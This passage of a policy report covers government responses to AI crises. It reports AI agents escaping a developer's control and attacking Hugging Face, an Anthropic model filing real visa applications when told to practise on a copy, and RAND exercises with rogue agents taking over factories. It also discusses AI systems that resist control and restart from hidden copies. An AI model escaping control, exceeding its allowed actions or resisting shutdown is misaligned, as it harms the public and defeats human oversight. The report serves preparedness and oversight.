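Members of Congress also wrote to OpenAI. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the attack as it happened. Twenty-nine House members sent 23 questions on 10 August and asked the company to release its logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They wanted to know whether OpenAI had been monitoring the agents, whether anyone had warned it beforehand and how often its models had escaped before.

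These questions address what went wrong more directly than the Kill Switch Act does. It would have been better to have the answers before drafting a remedy, but a company doesn't have to reply to a letter.

On 23 July six House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, seven weeks after publishing a discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill would require independent security audits of the developers of the most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner had proposed that the National Security Agency test such models before public release. The Hugging Face attack came from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to sell, so testing or audits that began only when a model was ready for release would not have helped. Audits that covered a company's internal testing network could have found the weak server.

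Meanwhile, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary testing framework in early August, about when it was due, but declined to publish it. Some secrecy is sensible, because a public list of hacking tests could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But the government could have kept the tests secret and still published who makes decisions, how long they take and how a company can object. Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress.

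In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass his AI kill switch bill by the end of the year (CNBC, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in mid-September the Senate had three AI proposals of its own, including another kill switch bill, but no timetable for a vote on any of them. By early December, Congress had passed none of the main proposals to regulate frontier models.

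### A fast order and slow laws

Lutnick's order took effect within a day of Jassy's call to Bessent, but Congress had still not passed a new law four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure. If someone had found a jailbreak that unlocked all of Fable 5's hacking abilities, only the executive branch could have acted in time. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, admitted that Congress was "struggling to keep up", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

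Congress can act quickly. In 2008 it passed the bank rescue within two weeks of receiving the Treasury's draft, when share prices were falling and members could see the harm in waiting. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the immediate danger seemed to have passed.

The slower process made mistakes easier to catch. The Kill Switch Act was public, and a journalist found a serious gap in it before it could do any harm. Lutnick's letter was private until Bloomberg published it four days later, after Anthropic's customers had lost access. He reversed the order after 18 days, which is quicker than Congress usually repeals a law, but some effects outlasted the order. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that by late July Secretary of State Marco Rubio was asking American diplomats to push back against talk of a US "kill switch" on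 technology that other countries depend on.

The two cases prove that an American government can withdraw a widely used AI model within a day, without a review by other agencies and without publishing a technical case for doing so. They can't show how often governments would do this, or whether another administration would have acted differently. Comparing them also can't show how much the quarrel with Anthropic mattered, because the incidents differed in other ways too, with one involving a public product and a possible future attack, and the other an internal test and an attack that had ended. The most useful missing evidence is what CAISI knew about Fable 5 on the morning of 12 June, and whether anyone in the talks asked about it.

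## What simulated AI crises show about preparation

Two real incidents are too few to show how governments respond to AI crises, so researchers also ask officials to respond to invented ones. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials and discuss what to do about a scripted crisis. RAND, an American research organization, has run such exercises on AI since 2025. The exercises are good at revealing what officials would need but don't have, but are much weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would decide.

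### An attack by an unknown attacker

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux et al., *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025). Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. In each, 11 to 14 people played the principals who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official among its 12 members, while the fourth consisted entirely of officials.

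In the first turn, a cyberattack had hit driverless cars, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. Twenty-six people were dead in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories, for unknown reasons.

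What the players wanted to do in the first turn depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Autonomous AI agents | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread | Necessary partner |

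The players thought the United States could not mobilize against China and work closely with it at the same time. To contain the agents, each country would have to tell the other which of its networks were infected, which is information an enemy could use to plan an attack. Chinese leaders who saw American forces gathering near Taiwan would probably refuse to share it, and they might suspect that an American request to shut down their networks was a trick. A half-hearted mobilization would not help either, because it could end the cooperation without deterring anyone.

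Some actions made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. The players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government could start on these immediately, while investigators looked for the attacker. It could also have a devil's advocate challenge the case against the leading suspect before it acted against China.

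But in all four runs, the players doubted that the government could shut down so many machines, and they wanted ways to shut down only the riskiest. They didn't know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's existing list of critical sectors. This looks like the tendency to rely on the familiar when under threat, although the list may have been the best guide they had. Fear of further attacks also made them more willing to take aggressive or disruptive measures.

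*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which China starts a $200 billion, 12-month programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An American company then says it has built AGI first. The paper found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedure. As in 1914, the urgency came partly from what people believed about a rival.

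Knowing what caused a crisis does not always settle how to respond to it. RAND's Viral Uplift scenario began with the accidental release of a virus that someone had designed with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a key issue for the 119 participants was still whether to restrict AI models or to concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

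### Officials who could not agree that it was a crisis

RAND's European branch ran three exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly supported and funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake.

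*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports that the officials debated whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, using time they could have spent responding. They had no assessment of how exposed their countries' critical systems were, so they couldn't decide which to protect first. They also couldn't reliably test FlowGPT themselves, so they had to depend on what its developer chose to tell them, which might be biased.

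In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer was now of little use, because criminals could switch to the new model. The officials needed help from other countries, but international negotiations were too slow.

The debate about whether there was a crisis resembles Britain's delay in responding to Covid in February 2020. But governments don't always hesitate. In June 2026, American officials treated the Fable 5 jailbreak as an emergency within a day. A government can evidently be too slow or too quick to recognize a crisis, and agreeing beforehand on what counts as one would help in both cases.

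### How far to trust the exercises

RAND chose players who worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in it or came recommended, so they probably knew more about AI than a typical cabinet would. There were also only four groups. Even if only half of all such groups would doubt that a mass shutdown was possible, there would be a 6% chance (0.5⁴) that all four did.

The script shaped some of the findings. In Robot Insurgency, the briefing didn't identify the attacker, and the organizers made attribution one of the first turn's decisions, which helps explain why players thought it was important. Players then learned the attacker's identity for certain, whereas real investigators might disagree for months. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and its own analysts judged from notes which issues had mattered most.

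The role-play was light, nobody's life or career was at stake, and discussion lasted two hours, so the exercises can't show how fear or exhaustion affects a group. None of them had a control group, such as players who faced the same attack with a plan already prepared.

The most believable findings from these exercises are about what governments lacked. If officials who know their own departments can't name the most vulnerable power stations in an exercise, they probably couldn't name them in a real attack. It is much harder to predict what they would do if they had a list.

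### Thresholds for an emergency

An escalation threshold is a condition, agreed beforehand, that triggers a set level of government response. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reported that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response. The officials in the European exercises wanted such thresholds.

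Rules for escalating AI incidents are hard to design. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten incidents. Under these criteria, five incidents called for international coordination, two for a lesser alert and three for no response. The results show how such rules can fail, but not how often, because the team chose both the criteria and the incidents.

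One common fault is to wait for confirmed harm. Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do this in most cases. SB 53's thresholds include more than $1 billion of property damage. If escaped AI agents have done $1 million of damage when their developer notices them, and the damage doubles every 12 hours, it will pass $1 billion after ten doublings. A government that waited for that figure would start five days late. International health rules avoid this problem by requiring countries to report any case of smallpox at once. Gomez and colleagues propose AI equivalents, including a developer losing control of a model or someone stealing the files needed to run it.

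Another mistake is to judge each incident alone. The chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualized or otherwise non-consensual fake images an hour at its peak. Each image might count as moderate harm, but together the harm was severe. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to add up computer failures with the same cause.

A threshold that can be met before harm occurs will produce more false alarms. Suppose developers report 1,000 incidents a year and two are real emergencies. If the threshold catches both but also flags 2% of the others, the government will get about 22 alarms, 20 of them false. The first alarm should therefore trigger a small step, such as a call between technical staff within the hour, and disruptive steps such as a shutdown should have stricter thresholds.

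Thresholds also need specific wording. "A serious AI-enabled attack" would restart the debate that the European officials had, but "attacks on three hospitals in one day using the same model" probably would not. Leaders still need to be able to declare an emergency when no threshold has been crossed, because nobody can list every kind of crisis in advance.

### Technical staff and contacts with developers

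Somebody has to check whether an incident has crossed a threshold. The Robot Insurgency players wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI model quickly, but many noted that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies. A government could borrow engineers from AI companies, but the developer's own engineers might play down the fault and a rival's might exaggerate it. The government's own staff could at least repeat the most important test. They need access to the models before a crisis. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information from developers.

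Technical staff can help only if they learn of an incident in time. Reporting rules now set deadlines, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. The EU's voluntary code for developers allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches.

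These deadlines help only if the developer knows something has happened. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the company noticed in late September and told the police in early October. That month, the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a way to do so.

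A government can cheaply test its contacts at AI developers. An official could phone each developer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, describe an invented incident and ask for two people: an engineer who can read the model's activity records and a manager with the authority to shut it down. If nobody suitable calls back within an hour, both sides will know that their contact arrangements need fixing. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that AI executives have also been preparing for disasters, but with a focus on public backlash. A joint exercise between governments and developers would be more useful to ministers.

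### What to put in a response plan

A plan should set out who does what once an alarm proves real. In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test advanced AI agents. The practices are divided into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They include keeping evidence of what an agent did and strengthening its containment before restarting it.

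Under the guidance, a "control incident" also doesn't have to cause harm, as long as an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. Hoefer thinks this definition fits a case from earlier in 2026, when an Anthropic model that was supposed to practise on a copy of a government form filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real website. The State Department processed none of them.

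Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that plans for a large-scale loss of control must cover both accidents and AI systems that deliberately resist control. AI agents might accidentally exhaust an electricity supply because they interact faster than people can supervise them. For such accidents, he recommends automatic cut-offs, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. A system that deliberately resists control could adapt to a fixed response, so he proposes that officials authorize increasingly drastic steps, from isolating a few computers to shutting down networks or even power supplies.

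This division is sensible, but officials would have to know which problem they had. The Robot Insurgency players also wanted a quick way to tell an accident from an attack but had none. Gruetzemacher's plan is stronger on the condition for ending a shutdown, which the June 2026 order lacked. Officials would keep the restrictions until they had dealt with the threat itself, because an AI system could otherwise restart from hidden copies of itself.

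### Planning without predicting the crisis

The usual way to plan is to rank threats by likelihood and harm, then prepare for the worst. This works badly for AI because experts disagree so widely about what will happen. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose starting from a range of possible crises and asking what the government would need to be able to do in each. One of their examples is an unreleased frontier model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. The method has four steps, and the ratings below are invented to show how it works:

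1. **Choose varied scenarios.** Planners pick a type of crisis, such as loss of control, and three features that can each go one of two ways. They might ask whether a few people or many have access to the AI, whether the harm is tangible, and whether the AI has begun to improve itself. This gives eight combinations (2³), and planners look for a scenario to fit each, however unlikely it seems. The copied model is one of them.
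2. **List capabilities.** Each one pairs an action with a target. "Contain" and "computing power" together mean that the government can cut the model off from the computers it has rented.
3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Planners ask whether it applies, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. For the copied model, they might answer yes, no and yes, since a government with no list of cloud companies and no power to give them orders could not create both overnight. They then score effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3. The cut-off might score 3 for effectiveness and 2 for side effects, because other customers could lose service.
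4. **Apply a rule for choosing.** A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability would be at least partly effective without severe side effects. The cut-off would count here. It would not count under a stricter rule that allowed only the mildest side effects. The government prepares the capabilities that count in the most scenarios.

The researchers have tried this on only 13 of their 65 capabilities. They rated these themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and don't put much weight on the resulting order. Still, they judged that 12 of the 13 would usually need preparation. Getting institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. A government could therefore start by naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, which costs little.

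Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 worked would be 28% (0.9¹²). This is a good reason to test capabilities together in an exercise, since a government that checked them one at a time might think it was well prepared.

### China's four stages

China deals with AI emergencies through the four-stage system it already uses for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. Officials first try to prevent and prepare for emergencies, then watch for early signs, then limit the harm and rescue people, and finally rebuild. A national plan from February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards to monitor. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, issued a guide that applies the four stages to generative AI and sorts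 incidents into ten types and four levels of severity.

By contrast, the UK's risk register treats AI as a chronic risk. China's approach spares officials from having to invent a chain of command during the crisis. But it starts by sorting an incident into a known type, while capability-based planning looks for abilities useful in many types of incident. Governments could combine the two, using the Chinese stages to set the order of work and the ratings to identify what each stage lacks.

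The TC260 guide is not binding. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for a catastrophe underdeveloped because the country's AI rules mainly deal with harmful content and security. They want developers to commit to specific safety measures before their models reach dangerous levels of ability. Still, Chinese regulators have shown they can act fast. In early 2026 they restricted OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, in government agencies and state-owned companies over data security concerns. It is unclear whether the four-stage plan influenced this decision.

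### Whether preparation improves decisions

The strongest objection to this planning is that governments prepare for the wrong crisis. Pandemic flu topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. The flu plan may have done harm, because it helped ministers believe the country was ready. American planners made a similar mistake in the 2000s, when 12 of their 15 national scenarios involved terrorism.

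Capability-based planning only partly answers the objection. A government that could test millions of people quickly would have been better off in 2020 whichever virus had arrived. But the method still depends on which scenarios planners think of, and Mengesha and colleagues admit that another team would choose different ones. They recommend revising the list regularly. Exercises that don't fit the officials' plan would also help, because officials could practise noticing when to abandon the plan.

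The evidence suggests that preparation leads to better decisions, but it is mostly indirect. General Clay could call for an airlift within a day of the Berlin blockade because he had already proposed one. The "Break the Glass" memo gave the US Treasury a second remedy to turn to in 2008. Practice helped the students in Payne and colleagues' experiment cope with a tight deadline. None of these examples isolates the effect of planning, since governments that plan well may also be better at other things.

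International cooperation is a harder case. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. According to Mengesha et al.'s summary of that work, governments built their response networks for the 2008 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and Covid-19 during those crises. A crisis can therefore bring countries together, but the Robot Insurgency players wanted a private channel to China beforehand, because an AI agent might spread faster than diplomats could set up the channel.

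Exercises could provide better evidence on whether preparation helps. RAND may give future Robot Insurgency players a way to identify the attacker quickly, to see whether that improves their decisions. Researchers could go further and give a plan to a random half of the groups. Engineers who don't know which groups had the plan would then score every decision on the five tests of a coherent technical policy.

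Testing whether a plan helps groups choose a suitable remedy would take many more players than RAND has used so far. Suppose eight of ten groups with a plan chose a suitable remedy, compared with four of ten without one. If the plan made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 17% of the time. With 25 groups of each kind and the same success rates, it would occur less than 1% of the time. Fifty groups of a dozen players would require 600 people, 12 times as many as took part in Robot Insurgency.
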